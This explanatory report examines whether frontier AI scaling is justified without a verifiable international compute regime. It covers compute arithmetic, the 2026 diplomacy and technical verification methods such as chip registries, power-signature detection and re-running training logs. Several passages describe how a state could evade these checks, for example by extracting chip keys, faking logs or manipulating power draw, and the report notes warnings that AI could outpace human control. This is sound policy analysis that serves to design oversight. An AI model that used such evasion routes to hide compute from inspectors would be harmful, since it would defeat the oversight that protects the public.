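# Is it justified to scale up AI alone while no international regime can verify training compute?

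## What is being asked, and what limits exist now?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models. They have made each generation more capable largely by training it with more computing power, which the industry calls scaling. No treaty limits how much computing power a state or company may use to train a model, and no international body has the authority to inspect the data centers where training happens. The question is whether a state or company is justified in continuing to scale alone, without an agreement that also binds its rivals.

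People who would keep scaling mostly argue that a competitor would carry on anyway, and that nobody could tell whether it had kept a promise to stop. People who would stop or slow down answer that each side uses the other's speed to justify its own, and that the risk of losing control of a very capable system falls on everyone, including those who had no say in building it. Much of this dispute depends on what anyone can know about a rival's computing power.

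### Training compute

To train a model, a developer runs text and other data through it and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the data a little better each time. Every adjustment costs arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the whole process. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as the multiplication of two decimal numbers. For the main phase of training, engineers use a rule of thumb:

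training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a bit shorter than a word. Training a model on 100 trillion tokens, with a trillion parameters used on each token, would take about 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

The same rule helps explain why compute predicts capability. A model with more parameters can hold more patterns, and a model trained on more data has more to learn from, but both require more FLOP. In experiments across many orders of magnitude of compute, prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, provided the developer divides the compute sensibly between model size and data. Prediction error doesn't directly measure skills such as writing software or breaking into a network, and particular skills can appear earlier or later than the curve would suggest. But the broad pattern has held. Epoch AI, the nonprofit institute that keeps the main public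 database of AI models, reports in *AI scaling* that more compute, power and data have consistently led to better performance.

Capability depends on methods as well as compute, and as developers find better methods, the same capability gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. That estimate covers running models, not training them, and some of the fall comes from cheaper chips, but it suggests that a fixed limit in FLOP would allow increasingly capable models over time.

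The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by the institute's estimate (the 90% interval runs from four to six). In September 2026, the largest training run it knew of was still the one for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. There have almost certainly been larger runs, but developers seldom publish the figure, so "largest known" means the largest that outsiders could estimate with some confidence. Fivefold growth from Grok 4 would give about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by the middle of 2026, and informal estimates for the year's biggest models are a little above 10^27. So the public does not know the size of the largest run to within a factor of about two, even for companies in an open society with a busy trade press.

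### Why compute is the proposed point of control

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues that compute is a better place for a treaty to start than data, algorithms or what a finished model can do, though a treaty could in principle restrict any of these. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and even a model's own developer struggles to establish what goes on inside it. Frontier training requires compute, which is physical, so inspectors can detect and count it and suppliers can refuse to sell it. Its production and ownership are also concentrated. TSMC manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, and Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025.

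A training run's compute is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds the run lasts. An Nvidia H100, the usual yardstick, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training, and 40% of that is a good result in a large run. At that rate, 200,000 H100s would need nearly five months to reach 10^27 FLOP. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who also gives 200,000 chips as the minimum for a run of that size and thinks the real number would be higher. For comparison, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on around 25,000 chips of the previous generation, each about a third as powerful.

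That much equipment is hard to hide. Analysts measure a site in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would give the same performance. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle has roughly 700,000 of these and about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, so at the same ratio a training run using 200,000 would need about 300 megawatts. Outsiders can already find such sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a data center in Inner Mongolia, uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and information about chip supply to estimate the site's size at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. A November entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts that at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has well over a million H100-equivalents.

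The physical nature of compute makes a verification regime conceivable, but it is harder to say whether inspectors could make one work well enough. A satellite image can show a building and its cooling plant, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Most of the world's AI chips are not training frontier models at any given moment: Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025, for all purposes. Inspectors would also have to find smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes trade data that fit a pattern of more than $3 billion worth of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia, despite American export controls.

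### What "justified" means

"Justified" covers three questions. The legal question is whether any international or domestic law forbids the training run. The moral question is whether the actor may impose the risk from the training run on other people, given what it hopes to prevent or achieve. The prudential question is whether going ahead serves the actor's own interests, given how rivals will respond. The answers can differ, since a state might break no treaty by training an enormous model, yet expose foreigners to a danger they never accepted and end up less safe because its rival sped up in response.

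States and companies are also in different positions. States owe duties to one another under international law, and only states can make treaties, send inspectors or use force. A company answers to its own government, which could restrain it and its domestic competitors without a treaty. So "our rival will not stop" is a different claim when Anthropic makes it about OpenAI than when the US government makes it about China.

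Law and ethics both apply two tests when someone defends a dangerous act as a response to a threat. The act must be necessary, meaning that no less harmful course would avert the threat, and proportionate, meaning that the harm it does or risks is not excessive compared with the harm it averts. A government that says it must scale up AI to stay ahead of a hostile power is in effect claiming to pass both tests.

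In the other half of the question, "while no international regime can verify", verification means that one party, or an inspector, checks whether another party keeps its commitments. A verifiable regime would be an international agreement that both limits training compute and sets out agreed ways to check compliance. Researchers have drafted such agreements, but no government has adopted one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares drafts with caps from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and Grok 4's training compute already exceeds the lower caps.

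### The United Nations in September 2026

The closest any group of governments has come to asking for such a regime is a joint statement issued on September 21, 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Leaders of more than 20 countries and regions warned that frontier AI may develop faster than people's ability to control it, and asked for binding safety measures, including mandatory testing and independent assessment. They also suggested that UN members consider an international body to set standards, carry out verification and convene governments once the technology reached a certain level of capability. Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* lists Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the president of the European Commission among the signatories. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India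 did not sign, although the statement remained open for others to join.

Even if every country had signed, this would only have been a request for talks. The leaders proposed a trigger based on capability, which is harder to measure than compute. The countries that signed do not host the largest training runs, so the limits they requested would mainly bind others. That does not make them wrong, since people downwind of a reactor have a fair claim to a say in how it runs, but their influence is limited without the two governments that stayed away.

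The next day the US president, Donald Trump, used his speech to the Assembly to reject controlling AI through what he called a "globalist scheme". According to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), his government meant to encourage the technology rather than hold it back. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted stronger oversight and more cooperation in sensitive areas such as defense, but also said that France meant to compete in building frontier models. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, went furthest towards a slowdown. ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* reports that he called for the "responsible pacing" of AI development and for a multilateral risk management framework with independent oversight. Pacing, which a Secretary-General has no power to require, means deliberately slowing gains in capability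 so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development altogether.

### Washington and Beijing

Later the same week, Trump hosted China's president, Xi Jinping, for a three-day summit in Washington. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, which the White House named the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Trump's preferred term for the technology. They also agreed on a channel for contacting each other about serious AI incidents. Some people likened the channel to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear what sort of incident would qualify, or what each side would have to tell the other.

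A hotline is worth having because it can keep an accident from turning into a military crisis. But it doesn't show either side how much compute the other is using, and the two presidents did not agree on any limit for it to monitor. Trump told reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the American lead over China was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and gave that lead as a reason not to open American work to China.

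By mid-November the channel was still not operational, according to VOA (2026). The two presidents met again on November 19 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be a modest but useful step, because governments that test models in similar ways can compare results.

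The Shenzhen meeting added little that either government has made public. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff, 2026). This principle concerns the use of AI in war and does not limit how large a model anyone may train. Bessent also described no way of checking it. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

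The only hard constraint on compute between the two countries is the US restriction on selling advanced AI chips to China, which the United States tightened in the days before Shenzhen. That same week it announced a declaration with nine partner countries, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, on protecting AI supply chains from theft and smuggling. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings in AI. Export controls may well slow Chinese training runs, but they don't limit American ones, and China has not consented to them. They may also lead officials in Beijing to suspect that any proposal to cap compute is the same policy under another name.

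### Where the two governments stand on slowing down

The United States has been clear and fairly consistent in opposing international governance of AI. Before the summits, it and Paraguay cast the only votes against a UN scientific panel on AI, which 117 countries supported, including China and Russia; an American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, The Republic reported. The United States also voted against a UN resolution on military AI, though it had backed a similar one in 2024. It argued that the resolution might lead to "centralized control over a critical technology", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. In mid-September Trump called warnings that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*.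 In Shenzhen he conceded that the technology had some bad elements and needed care, but said the United States would not allow any "globalist" regulation to control or stifle it.

China's position is less clear. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, citing the state news agency, reports that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate to prevent security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. China voted for the scientific panel but did not join the call for binding measures in September. In its public statements around the two summits, it neither offered to slow its own development nor asked for a joint slowdown. A government can endorse "human control" while building data centers as fast as it can get chips, so the phrase shouldn't be read as an offer to limit development. It shouldn't be read as a refusal either, because nobody has publicly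 proposed a specific, checkable limit to Beijing and been refused.

In the United States, employees of AI companies have issued a statement on pacing and the White House has reached an accord with the companies, but neither is an agreement with China.

### The Manchester Compact

The newest proposal comes from Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, who told a parliamentary committee on November 30, 2026 that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He drew on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute's experts said they were highly uncertain, but believed that on the current course AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and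 control them. They also wrote that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for the Compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
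- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The third of these is a form of verification, and if the G20 agreed to it in earnest, it would go beyond anything the two summits produced. But the experts would check how a company manages its risks. None of the four is a limit on training compute, so a company could satisfy all of them and still train a model ten times larger than its last.

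Few people know what form the Compact will take, and it will need the approval of both the United States and China, according to Politico's reporting from early December, summarised in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Politico expected Burnham to avoid any substantial move at the G20 summit in Miami in December and to begin with private talks instead. The AI Security Institute is due to publish draft technical standards before Miami. Leaders are supposed to agree the Compact at a summit in Manchester on November 27 and 28, 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. If training compute keeps growing at the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2020, the largest runs will by then be about five times the size of those under way when Burnham spoke.

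## How could inspectors check how much compute a training run uses?

Inspectors have to work out a training run's compute from the chips, because they can't reliably determine from the finished model how many FLOP went into it. They need to count the chips, search for undeclared ones, and find some way to tell what the declared ones were doing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the job into four checks. The inspected party declares its large clusters and what it ran on them. Inspectors then check that the declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large job, and that no large cluster is missing from the declaration. A party could cheat by exploiting a gap in any one check, so the regime is about as strong as the weakest of the four. Declarations aren't enough on their own, and the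 UN Scientific Advisory Board makes the same point about the self-reporting rules that several governments already have.

### Which clusters matter

At about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, one H100 does roughly 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. So for any limit on training compute:

days needed ≈ limit ÷ (number of chips × 3.5 × 10^19)

A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 290,000 chip-days, or 96 days on 3,000 chips. Sixteen chips would need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24.

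| Limit (FLOP) | Chip-days | H100s to reach it in 90 days | H100s to reach it in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^22 | 290 | 4 | 1 |
| 10^24 | 29,000 | 320 | 80 |
| 10^25 | 290,000 | 3,200 | 790 |
| 10^27 | 29 million | 320,000 | 79,000 |

The figure of sixteen chips comes from a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt dangerous AI development. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22, and monitor clusters of about 16 or more H100s. A developer with 15 chips would need more than five years to break the ban, but only 19 days to reach 10^22 FLOP. To catch every run that could reach 10^22 FLOP within three months, a registry would have to include clusters as small as four chips, half the number in a standard H100 server. Registration at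 16 chips would therefore protect the ban, but the reporting of smaller runs would depend mostly on developers' honesty.

A higher limit makes the registry much less burdensome. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, a cluster of 5,000 chips would need nearly sixteen years to reach it, so inspectors could ignore most universities and ordinary businesses.

The arithmetic holds only if each cluster works alone. If one owner could link twenty unregistered 16-chip clusters well enough, the combined 320 chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. A registry therefore has to record how many chips are in each building, who controls them, and which ones can work together. It also has to count in H100-equivalents, because newer chips do more computation per day.

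### Counting the chips

The easiest place for inspectors to start counting chips is the factory. According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), only ASML makes the lithography machines that advanced chips require, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and fewer than 20 plants fabricate the leading AI chips. Inspectors could record each new chip's owner and location in a register and require an update at each sale.

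Inspectors would then visit data centers, pick entries from the register at random and look for the chips. If a fraction p of the entries is false and the inspectors check k of them, the chance of finding at least one false entry is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1% of the chips had gone missing, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of revealing it, whether the site held 10,000 chips or a million. Between visits, cameras and guarded exits would stop chips from leaving. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to similar monitoring of exits under START, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

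Counting chips shows how much compute an owner could use, but not what the owner used it for. Inspectors need to enter the buildings where the chips are kept, but they don't need to see any code. The main secrets at risk are the sites' locations and sizes, which would interest anyone choosing targets for an attack. Baker and colleagues point out that the superpowers accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

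Scher and Thiergart estimate that a chip registry, inspections and cameras would each take less than a year to set up, and that full custody records along the supply chain would take one to three years. Chips already in use are harder to track because nobody registered them when they left the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's about 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, but perhaps a million chips would still be unaccounted for.

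There is also no agency to do the counting. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check nuclear programs. The agency's itemized lists of nuclear material have a natural counterpart in lists of data center hardware, but Krawec rates the feasibility of such lists as low because no body has the power to demand them. Krawec rates the feasibility of a public database of news, patents and shipping records as high because researchers could build it without asking anyone.

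Chips might eventually report their own location. A server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. A reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds can't have come from more than 1,500 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. Several servers in different places can narrow the position further. This method requires no visits and reveals only a chip's rough location, but a state that extracted the chip's key could have another machine reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a system is two to four years away. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of their work says that current chips still lack the tamper-proofing to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key.

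### Finding undeclared sites

National technical means are satellites, intelligence and other checks that need no permission from the state being watched, and they already exist. Satellite images can reveal a big data center such as the one at Horinger. Electricity records can reveal a large load that barely changes between day and night, though outsiders would need a utility's cooperation or a spy to get those records.

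A good photograph of an undeclared site is strong evidence that it exists. Finding no such site is weaker evidence that there are none, especially for sites below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which look much like other commercial buildings. This method mostly puts the watching state's secrets at risk, because publishing the evidence may reveal how the state got it. Smaller countries would often have to trust a stronger state's account of what it had found.

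Several proposals therefore combine intelligence gathering with a right to enter suspected sites. *How to Catch a GPU* lists "challenge inspections", which are visits to such sites, among the measures in a 2024 paper by Wasil and colleagues. That paper also includes inspections of chip factories, searches for illegal chip sales, and financial intelligence, which looks for payments that don't match declared activity. Few of these measures need new technology, but they do need a government to allow access to buildings it may have good reasons, innocent or not, to keep closed.

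Counting chips and searching for hidden ones depend on each other. *How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing hidden chips. Its comparison of eight proposals deals mostly with the monitored chips. But if inspectors registered every new chip, they would only have to search for hidden chips made before the agreement began, which would age and lose value. For similar reasons, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings.

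### Telling training from other work

Training a model and answering customers' questions involve much the same arithmetic but very different traffic between chips. When thousands of chips train a model together, each calculates corrections to the parameters from its own share of the data, and the chips must combine their corrections before the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters, that means exchanging about two terabytes at every step. A chip that answers a question in text sends out only a few bytes per word.

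Scher and Thiergart propose dividing data centers into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. A model's answers could still leave a pod, but the corrections that chips exchange during training could not leave fast enough for efficient training, so the pod could not contribute usefully to a large run. Inspectors could confirm this by examining the network equipment and keeping cameras on it, without seeing any code. The proposal probably needs only minor changes to existing technology, and Scher and Thiergart consider it one of the most effective options if countries needed verification soon.

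The limits would hinder legitimate work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video. Pod size also has to suit the limit on training compute. By the formula above, 128 isolated chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months, so a developer could break the MIRI ban using only those chips. They would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

Training also produces a regular cycle in a data center's power use. About once a second, the chips compute at high power and then draw less while they exchange results. Chips serving customers draw power less regularly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this cycle even as its speed drifts. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had not tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs only a meter outside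 the operator's control that takes two readings a second, and it reveals very little about the model. But the detector responds to any load with a similar cycle, and it has not been tested on a real data center's power feed.

Inspectors could also use the chips' own sensors. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, a 2026 workshop paper, found that power, temperature and utilization readings are enough to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model), without access to weights or training data. Using these readings adds no overhead because the chips already produce them, but the operator controls the hardware they come from.

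Power draw is a poor measure of how much computation a chip has done. The energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the voltage and even the numbers being multiplied, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated that in the worst case, inspectors with only power readings can't rule out hidden work larger than the machine's declared capacity. Further restrictions and checks, including re-running the declared work, reduced the hidden work that could go undetected to about 6% of capacity.

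### Logs and re-running

Re-running the training is the closest inspectors can get to auditing the FLOP figure itself. The developer keeps a log of the training run, including the code, the data in the order the model saw it, and snapshots of the parameters at regular intervals. For each entry, the developer gives the inspectors a hash, a short string computed from the entry that changes completely if even one character of the entry changes. The inspectors can use the hashes to detect later changes to the log, but they can't recover its contents from them.

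Afterwards the inspectors choose segments of the run at random. A computer that both sides trust loads the snapshot from the start of a segment, repeats the training on the logged data and compares the result with the next snapshot. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which develops the idea for customers who pay a provider to train or run a model, describes two tests. The hashes have to match exactly, which shows that nobody has altered the records. The recomputed numbers only have to be close, because different chips round differently. The checker accepts a segment if

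‖recomputed − logged‖ ÷ ‖logged‖ ≤ τ

where the double bars measure the overall size of a list of numbers, and the tolerance τ depends on the number format.

Inspectors can limit their work by checking a random sample of records. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) use the same formula as for missing chips to calculate that 3,200 random checks would expose false entries in 96% of cases, even if only one record in a thousand were false. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data center.

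If the samples match, the inspectors have good evidence that the declared work happened and of how much compute it took. They still don't know whether the chips did anything else, so they subtract the compute used for the confirmed work from the total the chips could have supplied, and check whether the remainder is large enough for a forbidden run. This method is called compute accounting.

Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and inspectors review 90 days of use, or 9 million chip-days. To rule out a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP, they can leave at most 29,000 chip-days unexplained, or about 0.3%. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, they can leave about 3% unexplained. An uncertainty of 6% would be too large in both cases. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, they would need to check very little, because the whole site couldn't reach it in 90 days. Lower limits therefore require far more precise accounting and a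 much longer register.

Re-running also requires more sensitive access than any other method here. The trusted computer needs the code, the training data and the model's weights (its parameters), which are what a company or an intelligence agency most wants to protect. Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply the machines and secure them against tampering, while the inspected party would control everything that leaves the room, so that little more than a pass or a fail gets out. Scher and Thiergart call this mutual trust "a tall order". A dishonest developer might also fake a log that passes partial re-running, and researchers don't yet have a complete defense against that.

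### Devices on the network and features inside the chip

Inspectors could attach devices to the data center's cables instead of relying on the developer to record its own traffic. Cankaya and colleagues describe a gateway that all data entering or leaving a data center would have to pass through. It computes hashes of the traffic and sends only those to the inspectors, who can later pick some and ask the operator to produce the matching data for a check in a secure facility. It also randomizes the timing and spare fields of data packets, where an operator might hide a message. Optical splitters let each side watch the other's equipment, so they don't need a processor that both sides trust.

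The gateway is meant to stop the operator from sending a secretly trained model out through the cables, but it doesn't prevent the training run itself, and it relies on physical security to keep anyone from carrying the model out. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Devices that tapped the traffic between individual chips would capture far more, but according to Baker and colleagues, the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips.

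In principle, the most precise method uses the chip itself. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software. In a process called attestation, that software could keep a cryptographically signed record of the chip's work to certify that a particular model came from particular code and data. Combined with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside an approved program, attestation could in theory let inspectors check what they need to know without revealing anything else.

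Limited versions are already on the market, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But the security would have to withstand a government that has the chip in its own building and years to work on it. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers generally can't fix a flaw in the silicon once the chip is made, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

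A compromise is to put a simpler security processor next to the AI chip and seal both in a tamper-proof box. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one such system in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Building the security into the AI chips themselves might take three to five years.

### Six layers of verification

None of these methods is strong enough to support an agreement alone, so Baker and colleagues arrange them in six layers, three that use technology and three that use people. Each layer would ideally cover all four of the checks they identified, so that if one failed, others might still catch the violation.

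| Layer | Access it needs | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | Confidence in the chip's design, maker and software | Models and code, if the security fails | Partial versions exist; robust ones probably need years |
| Network taps | Devices on the cables | Traffic between machines, unless inspectors get only hashes | Designs and pilots |
| Analog sensors with re-running | Meters in the data center and a trusted cluster | Little from the meters; code, data and weights from re-running | Pilots, with technical problems unsolved |
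| Whistleblower programs | Regular private contact with staff | Anything staff reveal beyond the agreed questions | Usable at short notice |
| Interviews | Staff who must answer narrow questions | The same | Usable at short notice |
| National intelligence | No permission | The watching state's sources and methods | Already in use |

The layers that depend on people work because a large training run involves many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, not counting the electricians and builders. Any of them might report a violation or contradict a colleague in an interview. They can also expose attempts to defeat the technical layers, since someone has to tamper with the chips or falsify the log. However, a government can choose a small, loyal group and watch it closely. As AI takes over more of the engineering, the group can shrink further.

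Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually become confident in such a system, but that determined cheats could probably get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until research advances substantially. This is an informed judgment based on published work and 18 interviews with experts, and nobody has yet tested it at scale.

### How close is any of this to working?

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make verification hard. They assumed that developers can train large models across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency, better algorithms quickly make each chip more useful, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover that work. On those assumptions, they judged that rules about data center computations can't be verified today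 but could be after five years of serious effort. Their scheme would need special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centers and a jointly verified facility to process the sensitive evidence. Even after those five years, detailed rules for AI in weapons would remain hard to check.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an agreement needed very soon, largely because they imagine governments granting more access. If inspectors may read the code, they can establish what chips are doing without new hardware. If governments refuse that access, the developer can switch the chips off, and inspectors can use existing equipment to confirm that a machine is drawing no power. *How to Catch a GPU* treats shutdown as the last resort when monitoring leaves too much doubt. Shutdown is expensive because idle chips earn nothing.

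So compute limits are unverifiable only if the agreement lets both sides keep their chips running and their code secret. A cruder agreement, with registered chips, resident inspectors, restricted networks and some machines switched off, could begin within about a year if both governments wanted it, though getting them to want it is a big political problem rather than a technical one.

The newest work tries to narrow the gap between these two kinds of agreement. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum published on November 24, discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspections and interviews fit most naturally under oversight, re-running and cryptographic records under proof, and meters, taps and chip features under infrastructure.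 The paper stresses that some mechanisms are more mature than others and that the two countries need research both can trust, since neither is likely to accept a sealed device that the other designed alone. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong's commentary on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, also favors tamper-evident records and cryptographic proofs that disclose nothing about a model's weights. Neither publication commits Beijing to anything, but they show that interest in verification isn't confined to the West.

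Some of the equipment is now in trials. The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot for re-running work on a rack of Nvidia H200s with network taps. Lucid Computing operates a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification devices and publishes the results, including the failures. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for pacing AI development (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the builders need guidance from governments and companies on which claims to make checkable first, because some of the tools can check only one.

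## How reliable would verification have to be?

The usual standard in arms control is that inspectors should find any violation large enough to matter, early enough for the other side to respond. They have never been required to catch every violation. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, defended this standard in a speech in December 1987, a week after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which banned their intermediate-range missiles. The CIA's *DDCI STATEMENT BEFORE THE SENATE SELECT COMMITTEE ON INTELLIGENCE* (1988) includes a copy of the speech. Nitze admitted that the Soviets might hide a missile somewhere on their territory, but argued that they couldn't test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing, and that the missiles would have little military value otherwise. Only inspections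 anywhere and at any time could offer more certainty, and Nitze didn't think it was in America's interest to give Soviet inspectors that right in the United States.

A cheat usually has to hide several things. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper on an earlier missile treaty, counted four stages that the Soviets would have to conceal to field a new weapon: development, testing, production and deployment. If American intelligence had an even chance of spotting each one, all four would escape notice about 6% of the time. That assumes the four chances are independent, which makes detection look likelier than it is, since a government that can hide a test site is probably good at hiding factories too. The same reasoning applies to a secret training run, which requires someone to obtain the chips, house and power them, and recruit the engineers.

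How reliable the checks must be also depends on how much harm one missed violation could do. Gottemoeller (2010), in *The New START Treaty*, told the Senate that the United States could detect significant Russian cheating well before it became a threat. Part of the reason was that American submarines and bombers could have survived an attack and responded even if Russia had cheated on a large scale, so the United States could tolerate finding out fairly late. It isn't clear that states would have similar protection against a rival's secret training run. Late discovery would be tolerable if rivals could catch up within months, but discovering a run a year later would be of little use if it had given one state a lasting advantage or produced a system that nobody could control.

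### A "significant quantity" of compute

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has quantified the standard. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of nuclear material that could be enough to make a bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components: seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Detection time should roughly match this conversion time, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, though the agency may accept longer times in states where it has found no sign of undeclared activity.

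These numbers depend partly on budgets and politics. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, calculates that if the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its member states would have to pay for the extra inspections. Under the current figure, a state might be able to divert enough plutonium for a weapon without reaching the inspectors' threshold.

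For AI, the significant quantity would be the smallest training run that could produce the kind of model a treaty aims to prevent. Nobody knows how large that run is. The limits in the draft treaties span a thousandfold range, while the two plutonium figures differ by a factor of two.

Chips also differ from plutonium because their computation adds up over time. Four kilograms of stolen plutonium will still be four kilograms next year, but even a small stock of hidden chips will eventually do enough computation to reach any limit on training compute. A treaty can therefore tolerate hidden chips only if there are too few to reach the limit before inspectors find them and governments respond.

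*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what AI verification can learn from arms control, points out that a regime provides information but not a warning if it detects a training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

### If 1% of the chips are missing

Suppose a state holds 5 million H100-equivalents and hides 1% of them. Those 50,000 chips, working together at normal efficiency, would reach 10^25 FLOP in about six days and 10^27 FLOP in about 19 months. Inspectors who visited every three months would probably miss the smaller run, but they would have several chances to stop the larger one.

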